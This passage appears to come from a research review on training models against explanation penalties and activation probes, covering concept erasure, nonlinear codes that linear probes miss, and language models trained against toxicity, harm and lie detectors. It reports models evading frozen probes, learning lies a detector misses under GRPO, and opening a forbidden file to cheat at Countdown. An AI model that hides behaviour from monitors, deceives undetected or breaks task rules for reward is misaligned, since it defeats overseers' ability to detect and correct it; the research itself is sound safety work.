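A developer can counter re-encoding by recomputing the direction during training. The encoder can then satisfy some penalties by no longer encoding the background. This happened under the gradient-times-input penalty, where the average activations for images of the same kind of bird on land and water backgrounds moved together during training until they nearly coincided. They stayed apart under the gradient penalty.

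The two penalties behave differently because the encoder can remove the gradient-times-input penalty by reducing q = ⟨z, v⟩, the amount of the concept in the activations, to zero. If g is the gradient along the direction v, the penalty is (gq)². A simplified analysis ignores the label loss and treats g and q as two numbers that gradient descent can change freely. The penalty's gradients are 2gq² with respect to g and 2g²q with respect to q, so g² and q² shrink at the same rate, 4g²q². The factor that starts out smaller therefore reaches zero, and the other does not. The model no longer relies on the background if g reaches zero, whereas the activations no longer contain the background along v if q does.

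Fel and colleagues tested this by weakening the gradient that passed through q. When the gradient was weak, the original probe detected the background as well as it did in a model trained without a penalty. Above a critical strength, the probe abruptly failed. The simplified calculation also predicts a sudden switch, because weakening the gradient slows the decline of q² enough for g² to reach zero first. But in the experiment, the critical strength was lower for larger penalties. The calculation does not explain this, probably because it leaves out the label loss. Completely blocking the gradient through q stops the penalty from reducing q, so the model can rely less on the background while the background stays detectable.

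Retraining did not always erase the background information completely. In one set of runs with DINOv2, new probes trained on the retrained model's activations still detected the background with an AUROC of 0.84, down from 0.98. Nonlinear probes scored at most 0.02 higher than linear ones, so the remaining information was mostly in linear form. In ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, the same penalty left the background easy for a new linear probe to detect, so the outcome depends on the architecture as well as the penalty.

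A model cannot rely on information that its activations no longer contain, so full erasure would solve the original problem. But it would also make oversight harder, because a developer could no longer use those activations to check whether an unusual background was present when the model made a mistake.

### A code that linear probes miss

The third outcome appeared when the team applied LEACE at block 9, an intermediate block of DINOv2, and kept training the whole network. At that block, the original direction had an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted linear probe reached 0.59, but a nonlinear probe still exceeded 0.98. Linear probes worked again within two more layers. Projection and INLP also reduced the original direction to chance at block 9, while a nonlinear probe could still detect the background.

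A refitted linear probe can score above 0.5 AUROC even after LEACE succeeds. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when the group means are equal, because AUROC compares rankings. Suppose three water images score −1, −1 and 2, and every land image scores 0. Both groups average 0, but a random water image outscores a random land image only a third of the time. Reversing the signs gives an AUROC of 0.67. A value of 0.59 is therefore compatible with successful linear erasure.

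The background survived in the covariances, which describe how activations vary together. To see how this can work, let b = ±1 be the background and let c = ±1 be some unrelated property, such as whether the bird faces left or right. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. For these values,

ReLU(b + c) = ½(1 + b + c + bc)

Both sides equal 2 when b = c = 1 and 0 for the other three combinations, so one ordinary unit contains the product bc. Linear erasure on a layer of such units can remove the b term but leaves the product. If birds face left and right equally often on each background, bc averages zero on both, and a linear probe cannot use it to tell the backgrounds apart. A probe that also has access to c can recover the background by multiplying c by bc, which gives b.

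A later layer can do the same. Given c and bc, another ReLU unit computes

ReLU(c + bc) = ½(1 + c + bc + b)

which contains b in linear form again. This would explain why linear probes recovered above block 9. The exact code in DINOv2 may be different, since the experiment shows only that the information was in the covariances.

The explanation penalties of Fel and colleagues did not have this effect on Waterbirds. When applied at block 9, they left the AUROC of the original direction between 0.98 and 1.0, and worst-group accuracy ranged from 85.9% to 93.8%. Both results are better than those of the erasure methods, but the same penalties gave higher accuracy at the final layer.

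### How often to refit

Fel and colleagues simulated a developer who projects out a feature, finds that a refitted probe can detect it again, projects out the new direction and repeats. They used a small residual network with one ReLU block below the projection and one above it. The label depended on several intended features and one spurious feature. After the first projection, they trained the network for another 6,000 steps, recomputing the projection at intervals.

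They measured R², the share of the variation in the spurious feature that a probe can predict from the activations. They also fitted a new erasure projection to the current activations and measured the network's accuracy immediately after applying it. If accuracy stays above the maximum possible without the feature, the network must still be using the feature in a form that linear erasure does not remove.

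| Experiment | R² of a linear probe | Accuracy after a fresh erasure | Best possible accuracy without the feature | Best possible accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seed, refit every 20, 50 or 100 steps | 0.90–0.93 | about 0.50 | 0.652 | 0.806 |
| One seed, refit every 10 steps or fewer | at most 0.014 | 0.80 | 0.652 | 0.806 |
| Five seeds, refit every 20 steps, late in training | 0.12–0.27 | 0.79 | 0.608 | 0.792 |

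In the one-seed network, infrequent refits gave a linear copy of the feature time to grow back. The next erasure removed that copy along with some of the intended features, so accuracy fell to chance. With frequent refits, the linear probe could detect almost no trace of the feature, but the network was nearly as accurate as a model that could use the feature fully, and a nonlinear probe predicted the feature with an R² of 0.99. A developer who relied on the refitted linear probe would have concluded that frequent refits had fixed the network, although it still used the feature.

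The result at a given refit interval also depends on how long training lasts and on the details of the network, so 20 steps is not a fixed boundary. When the team ran a similar experiment with five random seeds and refits every 20 steps, the networks at first rebuilt a linear copy, as the one-seed network had, but in every run they had switched to a nonlinear code after about 600 to 800 steps.

The nonlinear code grew slowly because the lower block had to strengthen it while the upper block learned to decode it, and neither change helped much alone. The linear copy grew quickly but lost its progress at every refit, while the nonlinear code kept its gains. The ingredients of the nonlinear code were present even in an untrained network, where a nonlinear probe could predict the feature after a linear erasure with an R² of 0.94 to 0.95.

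A control supports this account. When the team removed the upper block, leaving only a linear layer to use the activations, refitting every 20 steps drove accuracy down to chance. The network could not decode the nonlinear code, and each erasure removed more of the intended features. Finding a feature with a nonlinear probe therefore does not prove that the model can use it, since that depends on the layers above.

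On Waterbirds, frequent refitting helped. The team used the gradient-times-input penalty and recomputed the background direction every 50, 500 or 5,000 steps. With updates every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. With updates every 5,000 steps, the attribution along the current background direction grew back between updates, and accuracy temporarily fell further after each one.

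The two experiments contradict each other less than they seem to. The learning rate was one millionth on Waterbirds and 0.05 in the toy network, so the Waterbirds encoder changed slowly enough that an update every 50 steps could easily keep up. The Waterbirds runs also used a penalty rather than a projection, and at the final layer the encoder could satisfy that penalty by erasing the background. The small gap between linear and nonlinear probes there gives no sign of a hidden nonlinear code. Still, the toy network shows that frequent refitting can fail in a way that a linear probe doesn't detect. A developer should therefore check accuracy on images whose backgrounds no longer match the birds, as this team did.

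### Five levels of monitoring

Whether a feature is still detectable after retraining depends on the detector. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels of monitoring, and each successive level lets the developer change more of the original probe.

| Level | Detector | When it can work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe, unchanged | The old probe can still separate inputs with and without the feature |
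| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | The feature has moved to another direction |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | The feature survives only in a nonlinear code |
| 4 | A new probe at a different layer | A later layer has turned the code back into linear form, or the feature survives elsewhere in the network |
| 5 | A separate model that examines the input or output | The feature is visible there, whatever the retrained model's activations contain |

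After LEACE at block 9, level 3 showed that the background was still there, though a developer who stopped at level 2 would have concluded that it was almost gone. Level 2 was enough in most of the team's experiments, including those on language models.

A correction can succeed even if the feature is still detectable at any of these levels. When the team froze DINOv2 and penalised only the classifier's reliance on the feature, worst-group accuracy exceeded 94% and the original probe worked as well as before, which suits a developer who wants to keep monitoring the background. A failed level 3 probe is harder to interpret, because the feature may be gone, or the probe may have been too small or had too few examples. Elazar and Goldberg's adversary failed to predict race from a model's activations, but a new classifier of the same size could predict it from the same activations.

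The levels also may not cover every way a network can hide a feature. Fel and colleagues note that a network could combine the feature with several others, or spread it across layers or positions in a text, and that each case might need its own detector. Their theory covers small networks with a single spurious feature, and some of the toy results come from a single seed.

They also leave open whether their mostly favourable results will hold at the scale of the largest models. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, reports that Goodfire had tested the technique only on models roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Thomas Fel told Booth that the company is betting on larger models having cleaner internal representations of concepts. If so, probes may work better on them. But a larger network also has more layers that could learn to decode a nonlinear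 code, and in the toy network, whether the feature remained usable depended on that ability.

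## Spurious features the tool did not flag

In the Waterbirds experiments, the researchers knew which spurious feature to look for because they had put it there. A developer with a real dataset may not know every spurious feature in it. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, removing a known shortcut can lead a model to exploit an unknown one. The usual tests would miss this because they only check whether the model avoids known shortcuts.

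### Searching without knowing what to look for

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can reveal a spurious feature to someone who does not know it exists. They used hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. To create a spurious feature, they changed the training images of one class by adding a hospital's text tag or vertical stripes, or by blurring the background.

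They first tested whether each model relied on the feature by adding it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. "Spurious" models switched to the class associated with the feature more than 85% of the time. "Normal" models did so less than 10% of the time for all three features.

The team used a similarity score to compare heat maps from input gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of input gradients. The score is 1 for identical maps and near 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the range of scores across the four methods for the hospital tag.

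| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model's map of a tagged image vs a map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged image vs a map of the tag alone | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Spurious vs normal model's map of an untagged image | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

The maps highlight the tag when the model relies on it and the image contains it (first row), but they also produce many false alarms (second row). On the dog photographs, the input-gradient maps of normal models resembled the tag more closely (0.76) than those of spurious models did (0.71). A developer running a retraining loop might therefore penalise a feature the model never used and still see it highlighted afterwards.

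The third row covers the case of a developer who has no tagged images. A map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image, so the developer would have to notice something odd about the rest of the map. For three of the four methods the similarity was at most 0.42, so the two models' maps differed. But the developer has no normal model to compare against, and the difference would not indicate that a tag was the cause.

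The blur was hard to find even for someone who knew about it. In the comparison from the first row, similarity was only 0.13 to 0.35.

Two other kinds of explanation also depended on prior knowledge of the spurious feature. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with examples. When Adebayo and colleagues tested for the spurious features, it detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts such as the wrist, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal models. The other kind ranks training examples by their estimated influence on a prediction. For a tagged test image, a spurious model's top-ranked examples were more likely to have tags, but a developer who does not suspect the tag has no reason to choose such an image.

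The team also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Participants who had not been told about possible spurious features gave the spurious model a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations may have made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. The median was 2 only among participants who knew what to look for and used TCAV. Only about a quarter of all participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, so experienced developers might do better.

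### Correcting one of two spurious features

Even when a tool correctly flags one feature, reducing the model's reliance on it can make the model less accurate on some images. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) studied this with UrbanCars, a dataset of composite images in which a model has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each image also has an urban or country background and an urban or country object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training data, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time.

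One of the tested corrections discards training images until every combination of car type and known spurious feature is equally common. The accuracies below, in per cent, are derived from the reported gaps.

| Features balanced | Only the background misleads | Only the object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2 | 86.6 | 28.8 |
| Object | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| Background | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
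| Both | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |

Balancing the object almost solved the problem of misleading objects, but accuracy with misleading backgrounds fell by 49 points. The loss of training data probably contributed, since balancing one feature leaves about a tenth of the images and balancing both leaves about a hundredth. But with three other corrections too, the accuracy gap for one spurious feature widened whenever Li and colleagues used labels only for the other. One method that used both sets of labels reached 87% to 89% in all three situations.

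None of these corrections penalises an explanation, but Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, describes a mechanism that could apply to explanation penalties too. In a simplified linear model, each feature has a strength

s = log( p / (1 − p) )

where p is the probability that the feature points to the correct class. The model adds the strengths of the features that point to the correct class and subtracts the strengths of those that point to the wrong one. It classifies the image correctly if the result is positive.

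In UrbanCars, p is 0.95 for both the background and the object, so each has a strength of 2.9. If the car itself points to the correct class 90% of the time, its strength is 2.2. When only the background points to the wrong class, the object cancels it out, so the total is 2.2 + 2.9 − 2.9 = 2.2 and the model is right. Once a correction removes the object's influence, the total is 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7 and the model is wrong.

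In this example, the model's reliance on the background has not changed, so a wider accuracy gap does not prove that the model relies more on the remaining feature, although Li and colleagues interpret it that way. Reliance can also grow. Suppose a linear model has three features that always agree, one intended and two spurious. Ordinary training from zero gives each a weight of 1/3. Penalising one spurious feature raises the other two weights to 1/2, so the model relies more on both the remaining spurious feature and the intended one.

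The correction still helps in the worst case, when both features mislead. Removing the object's influence then raises the total from 2.2 − 5.8 = −3.6 to −0.7. Alavi proves that in this linear model, correcting more features never lowers worst-group accuracy, though accuracy in other groups can fall.

Experiments with deep networks mostly agreed. Alavi trained a network on bird photographs with two spurious features, the background and a watermark, and corrected each by randomising it in the training images. Correcting the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 85.8%. Correcting both features raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. Another test used images of cats and dogs with eight artificial spurious features. Correcting four of them lowered accuracy by an average of 42.4 points on images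 where only uncorrected features were misleading.

A retraining loop can also end too early when there are many spurious features. With eight, randomising a single feature rarely changed the predicted class, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed predictions found no spurious features in three of five runs, while one that measured changes in the class score found all eight. A developer whose tool flags only features that change the prediction could therefore stop before correcting anything.

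The spurious features a tool finds can also depend on how long the model has trained. After one pass through the UrbanCars data, an ordinary network's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6% of the time. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Some methods infer the spurious feature from such an early model. When Li and colleagues applied two of these methods after one pass, the background gap shrank and the object gap widened. When they applied them after two passes, the object gap shrank and the background gap widened.

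Li and colleagues also found a spurious feature in ImageNet that ordinary validation would miss. Many training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark, but no validation photographs of cartons do. Adding a similar watermark to all the validation images lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The evidence that correcting one problem worsens another is weaker here. Training against reliance on texture increased the watermark's boost to carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points, but each class has only 50 validation images, so the difference is three images.

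### Pruning what the developer never checked

*Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) considers a developer who receives a model from someone else and has only a small dataset without the spurious feature. The model's predictions and explanations on these data are all correct, so a retraining loop would normally have nothing to penalise and would leave the model unchanged. Linhardt et al. instead weaken the parts of the model that these examples do not use.

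Their method tries to preserve the approved explanations while making the model less sensitive to everything else. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation aᵢ by

cᵢ = E[aᵢ²] / (E[aᵢ²] + λ)

where E is the average over the approved examples and λ sets the strength of the pruning. Suppose λ = 1. If one activation detects horses and has an average square of 9, the method keeps 90% of it. If another detects a copyright tag that never appears in the approved examples, its average square is zero and the method removes it. A single activation may respond to both horses and tags, so a second version applies the same rule to the main directions in which the activations vary.

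In one test, Linhardt and colleagues added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive film reviews used to train a classifier. When they added it to every test review, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 50%, which is chance level. Pruning with 2,000 reviews that lacked the sentence raised this to 88.8% but lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews to 90.1%. The shortcut would have been hard to guess, because the model split "unrefined" into pieces, one of which was "fine", and no shortcut developed when the team left "unrefined" out of the sentence.

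Results on images varied more. For skin lesions, the second version of the method raised accuracy on images with added coloured patches by more than 10 percentage points, but did not fully remove the patches' effect. Ordinary retraining on clean images barely changed that accuracy, so retraining on data without a shortcut does not necessarily stop a model from using it. On photographs of mountain bikes with an added grey frame, none of the methods improved on the original model.

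Pruning can also remove useful evidence that is rare in the approved examples. In a blond-hair classifier, pruning reduced the influence of shirt collars, which had counted against blondness, and the model found more of the blond men. But it found fewer of the blond people who wore hats or appeared in blurry photographs. Their hair was harder to see, and the model had depended on weaker cues.

The developer cannot measure the benefit of pruning without examples of the unknown feature, so Linhardt and colleagues chose the strongest pruning that lowered accuracy on clean validation data by no more than 5%. The method also needs approved examples that lack the spurious feature. If those examples contain chest drains, for instance, pruning may preserve the model's response to drains.

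### Using AI to find candidates

Two papers from November 2026 use AI to search for spurious features. Alavi uses a vision-language model to caption images that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, along with images it classifies confidently. A language model turns the differences into hypotheses, which Alavi tests by editing the images. On the bird photographs, the method identified both the background and the watermark, though in one run it found the watermark only after correcting the background. Worst-group accuracy reached 98.0% with exact edits but only 78.9% with AI-generated edits, mainly because many of the AI-generated edits failed to change the spurious feature.

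Mistakes are less informative when the spurious feature predicts every training label. Fel and colleagues studied this case with chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection. Their training set had 576 patients with both a pneumothorax and a drain, and 576 with neither. They froze RAD-DINO, an image encoder for X-rays, and trained only a linear classifier on its activations.

To find candidates, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to approximate the activations z as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

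z ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here b is a constant, dᵢ is a learned direction and fᵢ is how much of that direction is present. The dictionary had 12,288 directions, or features, but at most 64 could be active at once. This limit tends to make each feature represent something specific, which a person or a language model can often name by looking at the images that activate it most.

The team kept the 120 features that best separated training images with and without a pneumothorax. They then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe each one and score it from 0 to 10. In one prompt they asked whether the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line, and in another whether it marked anything that was not itself evidence of a pneumothorax. The model received no drain labels. With the first prompt, 24 features scored at least 8. With the second, 38 did, including some for electrode leads, printed text and image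 borders.

The team then turned these features into directions to penalise. They ranked 600 other X-rays by how strongly each activated the selected features. Within each diagnosis, they paired high-ranking images with low-ranking ones, which gave 240 pairs. They took the average difference in activations as the first direction, then added up to seven more directions in which the differences varied most.

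The classifier's worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% when it was trained on balanced data. Penalising the subspace spanned by several directions matched or exceeded the accuracy from balanced data in several cases, and eight directions worked better than one.

The search partly depended on drain labels. The team had used them to select the 600 X-rays so that drains were equally common in images with and without a pneumothorax. This selection included the counterexamples missing from the training set. The validation score used to choose the settings also required drain labels.

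A subspace may work better because a drain does not always change the activations in the same way. Suppose a drain on the left moves them by (1, 1) and one on the right by (1, −1). If both are equally common, the average change is (1, 0). This average change has no effect on the score of a classifier with weights (0, 1), but a left-sided drain still raises the score by 1 and a right-sided one lowers it by 1. Penalising both dimensions removes both effects. The other explanation Fel and colleagues suggest is that the subspace includes several spurious features, such as drains and electrode leads.

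A third possibility is that the additional directions partly reflect differences in anatomy or image quality, since the paired images came from different patients. Penalising them could help simply by making the classifier less sensitive to irrelevant variation. Repeating the experiment with randomly paired X-rays would test this.

The test set had 100 patients, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain. That is enough to expose a classifier that detects only drains, but each patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points. An accuracy of 56% means 14 correct diagnoses out of 25, with a 95% confidence interval from about 37% to 73%. The results therefore cannot show that a penalty beats balanced training if the two differ by only a few patients. Even the improvement from 33.3% to 56.0% is fewer than six patients. The accuracies were averaged over three training runs, but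 this does not reduce the uncertainty from having so few patients.

Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low in small samples, because it is the lowest of several noisy estimates. If a classifier's true accuracy were 60% in all four groups, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 50%. Still, 56% is close to chance, so matching balanced training here does not make the classifier useful for diagnosis. The test groups differ only in pneumothorax and drains, so the scores don't measure whether the classifier stopped relying on the electrode leads, text and borders that the broader search found.

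## Language models trained against internal probes

In the vision experiments, developers wanted a classifier to stop using an irrelevant part of its input. Developers of language models more often want to change a behaviour, such as lying or helping with a harmful request. They use much the same retraining loop, in which they train a probe to detect the behaviour from the model's activations, retrain the model to lower the probe's score, and check again.

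One difference is that a language model's activations often should contain what the probe detects. The model has to recognise that a request is harmful before it can refuse it. Fel and colleagues therefore distinguish reliance on a concept from its expression, meaning its presence in the model's output or activations. Most experiments with language models try to reduce expression. The developer mainly cares about the text, and the probe estimates whether that text is harmful or deceptive.

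### The probe's score as a loss or as a reward

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each token produces activations at every layer, and a probe at one layer turns them into a score. Let π(τ) be the probability that the model writes the response τ, and let q(τ) be the probe's score for it. The average score is

E[q] = Σ π(τ) q(τ)

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Both factors depend on the model's parameters, so the gradient of the average has two parts:

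∇E[q] = Σ π(τ) q(τ) ∇log π(τ) + Σ π(τ) ∇q(τ)

The first part changes how often the model writes each response. The second part changes the activations that the same text produces, and therefore its score. Suppose a model answers a request harmfully 70% of the time, and the probe scores harmful answers 1 and harmless ones 0, so the average score is 0.7. Training can lower this average by making harmful answers rarer, which is what the developer wants. It can also lower it by changing the activations until harmful answers score 0, while the model still writes them 70% of the time.

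When a developer uses the probe's score only as a reward, no gradients pass from the score back through the model's activations. Reinforcement learning samples several responses and makes the better-scoring ones more likely, treating each score as a fixed number. Using the score as a loss lets gradients pass through the activations, so training can lower the score directly.

Even with a reward, the probe's score for a given text can drift, because every update changes the activations somewhat as a side effect. To prevent this, the developer can run the text through a separate model with fixed parameters and apply the probe to that model's activations. The model in training can then lower its score only by changing what it writes.

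Most of these methods also penalise the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of an earlier version. This helps preserve the model's other abilities.

### Toxic replies to online comments

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried both approaches on Gemma-3-1B, a small language model without safety training. The model replied to toxic comments from online discussions, and a text classifier classified each reply as toxic or not. The team fitted a probe on 500 examples to predict the classifier's output from the model's average activations at layer 20.

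The first experiment used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour one over the other. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. For each comment, the reply with the lowest probe score became the preferred response and the one with the highest became the rejected response. The probe was used only to select the pairs, so no gradient passed through it.

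In their second experiment, the team trained the model to imitate 10,000 toxic comments, as might happen when a model trains on unfiltered social media text. They added the probe's estimated probability of toxicity to the loss. Gradients passed through the activations, but the probe stayed fixed.

| Training | Toxic replies (%) | Training probes, AUROC | Refitted probes, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
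| DPO, text classifier selects the pairs | 11 | – | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe selects the pairs | 14 | 0.977 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes select the pairs | 15 | 0.987 | 0.992 |
| Imitation, no penalty | 38 | 0.974 | 0.958 |
| Imitation, penalty from one probe | 35 | 0.942 | 0.973 |
| Imitation, penalty from ten probes | 35 | 0.958 | 0.957 |

Before training, 22% to 23% of the replies were toxic. Preference training with probes reduced this share and left the probes accurate. Refitted probes did worst after training with the text classifier, although that training used no probe. So ordinary training on outputs can also make a behaviour harder to detect. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preferences based on a probe encourage the model to keep the differences the probe detects. But they ran each experiment only once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so this explanation needs more evidence.

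Applying the penalty during imitation slightly lowered the accuracy of the training probes, but refitted probes were about as accurate as they were without it. The model gave only three fewer toxic replies in 100 with the penalty, a difference well within sampling error. The penalty may have been too weak to change either the model's behaviour or its activations much.

AUROC also doesn't detect one way a probe can fail, because it depends only on how the probe ranks examples. Wehner and Fritz think fine-tuning lowered the probe's scores but mostly kept their order. Suppose toxic replies score 2, other replies score −2, and the probe flags anything above 0. If training lowers every score by 3, toxic replies score −1 and the others −5. The AUROC is still 1, but the probe flags nothing. A developer who retrains until the probe flags nothing would stop here, even though the model's replies haven't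 changed.

### Frozen and updated probes

Libon and colleagues (2026) saw something very similar when they trained models against a frozen probe in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. They started with two models that readily helped with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no moderation mechanism, and a version of Llama 3 8B whose tendency to refuse they had removed. They fitted probes to the layer 19 activations from 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers.

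At each of 50 training steps, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts. The loss for each token of its answers was

max(0, 1 + z)

where z is the probe's score and a positive score indicates harm. This loss is zero once the score is −1 or lower. Gradients passed through the activations, and a KL penalty on ordinary instructions limited other changes. The loss can affect behaviour because the activations at layer 19 also help determine the next token.

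With a frozen probe, the loss fell to zero but the harmful behaviour persisted. The team measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a score from 0 to 1 for how useful an answer is to someone making a harmful request. The score stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of probe. The activations of harmful and harmless answers had shifted together across the probe's boundary, but the two groups were still easy to separate.

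In the numerical example above, this shift reduces the loss for harmful answers from 3 to 0. Refitting the probe can reverse this reduction by moving its boundary to −3, midway between the two groups. Harmful answers then get positive scores again, so shifting all the activations by the same amount lowers the loss only until the probe is refitted.

Libon and colleagues therefore continued training the probe after every model update, using the original labelled answers and the updated model's activations on them, and harmfulness fell substantially. When Fel and colleagues reran this method, it lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.16 on Mistral and from 0.71 to 0.19 on Llama, while the models kept at least 95% of their performance on general tests. Fitting a new probe from scratch each time worked about as well as updating the old one. The updated probes rotated by up to about 90° during training,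 so the activations changed by more than a uniform shift.

The retrained models gave less harmful answers, but at the checkpoints the team selected, at most 1% of their answers to harmful prompts were explicit refusals. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the retrained Llama interpreted "bomb" as an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers appeared to comply but contained nothing usable, and a large share, especially from Mistral, was disrupted text. All of these count as improvements under this loss, because it penalises activations that look harmful but does not specify what a good answer would be.

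One attempt to reverse the change failed. Developers can make many models comply with harmful requests by removing a single refusal-related direction from their activations. This raised the standard Llama model's harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of models trained with updated probes by only −0.03 to +0.07. The retrained models already rarely refused, so there was probably little for the procedure to remove. Libon and colleagues did not test attacks designed for their method, and earlier research has shown that models can learn to evade activation monitors.

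Updated probes gave cleaner results for honesty. The team trained Qwen3-14B, which reasons in writing before it answers, against probes for dishonesty at 16 layers. They tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts a belief it has stated elsewhere. The model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with several. Its answers remained coherent. When asked to argue that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented a hoax, while the retrained model pointed out that the premise was false.

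### Lies that the detector misses

Using a probe only as a reward does not guarantee honesty either, because a model can learn to write lies that the probe misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied when this happens. They built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one conversation, an app has recommended inappropriate content to children, and when the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, the deceptive answer is no.

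They fitted a lie detector to activations from 5% of the conversations and used it to label the rest. To simulate reviewers who prefer a lie to the truth unless the detector flags it, they scored an undetected lie 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1.

If the detector catches a share t of all lies, an average lie is worth 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t, which is more than the truth only if t is below one third. If the detector catches 80% of lies, an average lie is worth −0.4. But a lie that the detector misses is still worth 2, so the best strategy is to find such lies and tell them. Whether a model discovers that strategy depends on how it is trained.

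Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. DPO learns from existing pairs of answers. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several new answers to each prompt and learns from their relative rewards, so it explores far more. Under some settings, GRPO produced models that deceived in over 85% of their answers. It produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or the KL penalty was strong enough. With DPO, deception stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.

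Each condition for honesty has a drawback. A detector that catches more lies also raises more false alarms. In this study, raising the false-alarm rate from 0% to 25% increased the share of lies caught from about 35% to 99.8%. Limiting exploration rules out some good answers along with the undetected lies, and methods that explore more usually perform better. A strong KL penalty keeps the model close to its earlier version, which helps only if that version was honest. Llama already had training in honesty, and Cundy and Gleave warn that a different starting model might give different results.

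This study used the detector only for labelling, and the detector read the original model's activations. Training could not change those activations, so the deceptive models must have exploited either the wording of their answers or errors in the reward model trained on the labels. Libon and colleagues cite this study and *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues, for the view that the outcome depends on the quality of the detector, the training algorithm and the regularisation.

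### Peeking at a forbidden file

Fel and colleagues tested probe rewards in a task where cheating was easy. Qwen3.5-9B played Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The model had to read the numbers from one file, and the prompt gave only a range that included the target. A second file contained the exact target, but the model was instructed not to open it.

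A solution after n attempts earned a reward of

r = 0.8 + 0.2/n

so a correct first attempt earned 1 and a correct second attempt 0.9. Failures earned nothing. The reward did not depend on whether the model had opened the forbidden file. There was also an honest way to get the full reward, because the target was always the lowest number in the range. A model could learn this pattern without looking at the file.

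The team estimated a direction v in the activations z that distinguished forbidden actions from permitted ones. They scored each attempt at the task by the largest value of ⟨z, v⟩ over its tokens, so that a model could not hide one suspicious action among many harmless tokens. They then standardised the scores within each group of 32 attempts and subtracted up to 0.4 times the standardised score from the reward.

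With ordinary GRPO, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 0.15 to 1.00 within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. When the reward included the probe score, the model nearly stopped opening the file within about ten updates, and by the end it honestly solved 96% to 98% of the problems. This happened whether the score came from the model's own activations, with or without gradients passing through them, or from a separate frozen model, Qwen3.6-35B. These figures are averages over three runs.

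Two controls suggest that the content of the probe mattered. With a random direction in place of v, the model learned to peek just as it had without a penalty. This control is similar to the wrong-mask tests on images, and the probe reward clearly passes it. In the second control, before each update, the team discarded every attempt that had opened the file. This prevented peeking in only one of three runs, even though the filter identified peeking perfectly.

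Fel and colleagues then tested the trained models on 512 chess puzzles, without any training on chess. A forbidden file again contained the solution.

| Training on Countdown | Opened the forbidden chess file | Solved the puzzle honestly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Probe reward, model's own activations | at most 0.004 | 0.48–0.60 |
| Probe reward, separate frozen model | at most 0.004 | 0.71 |

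A rate of 0.004 is about two puzzles in 512, so the correction transferred to a new task, though the form of cheating was almost the same. The increase in honest solving is also useful evidence, because a model could succeed on Countdown by always aiming for the lowest number in the range, but that pattern would not help it play chess. Some of the improvement may come from models that stopped opening the file and attempted the puzzle instead.

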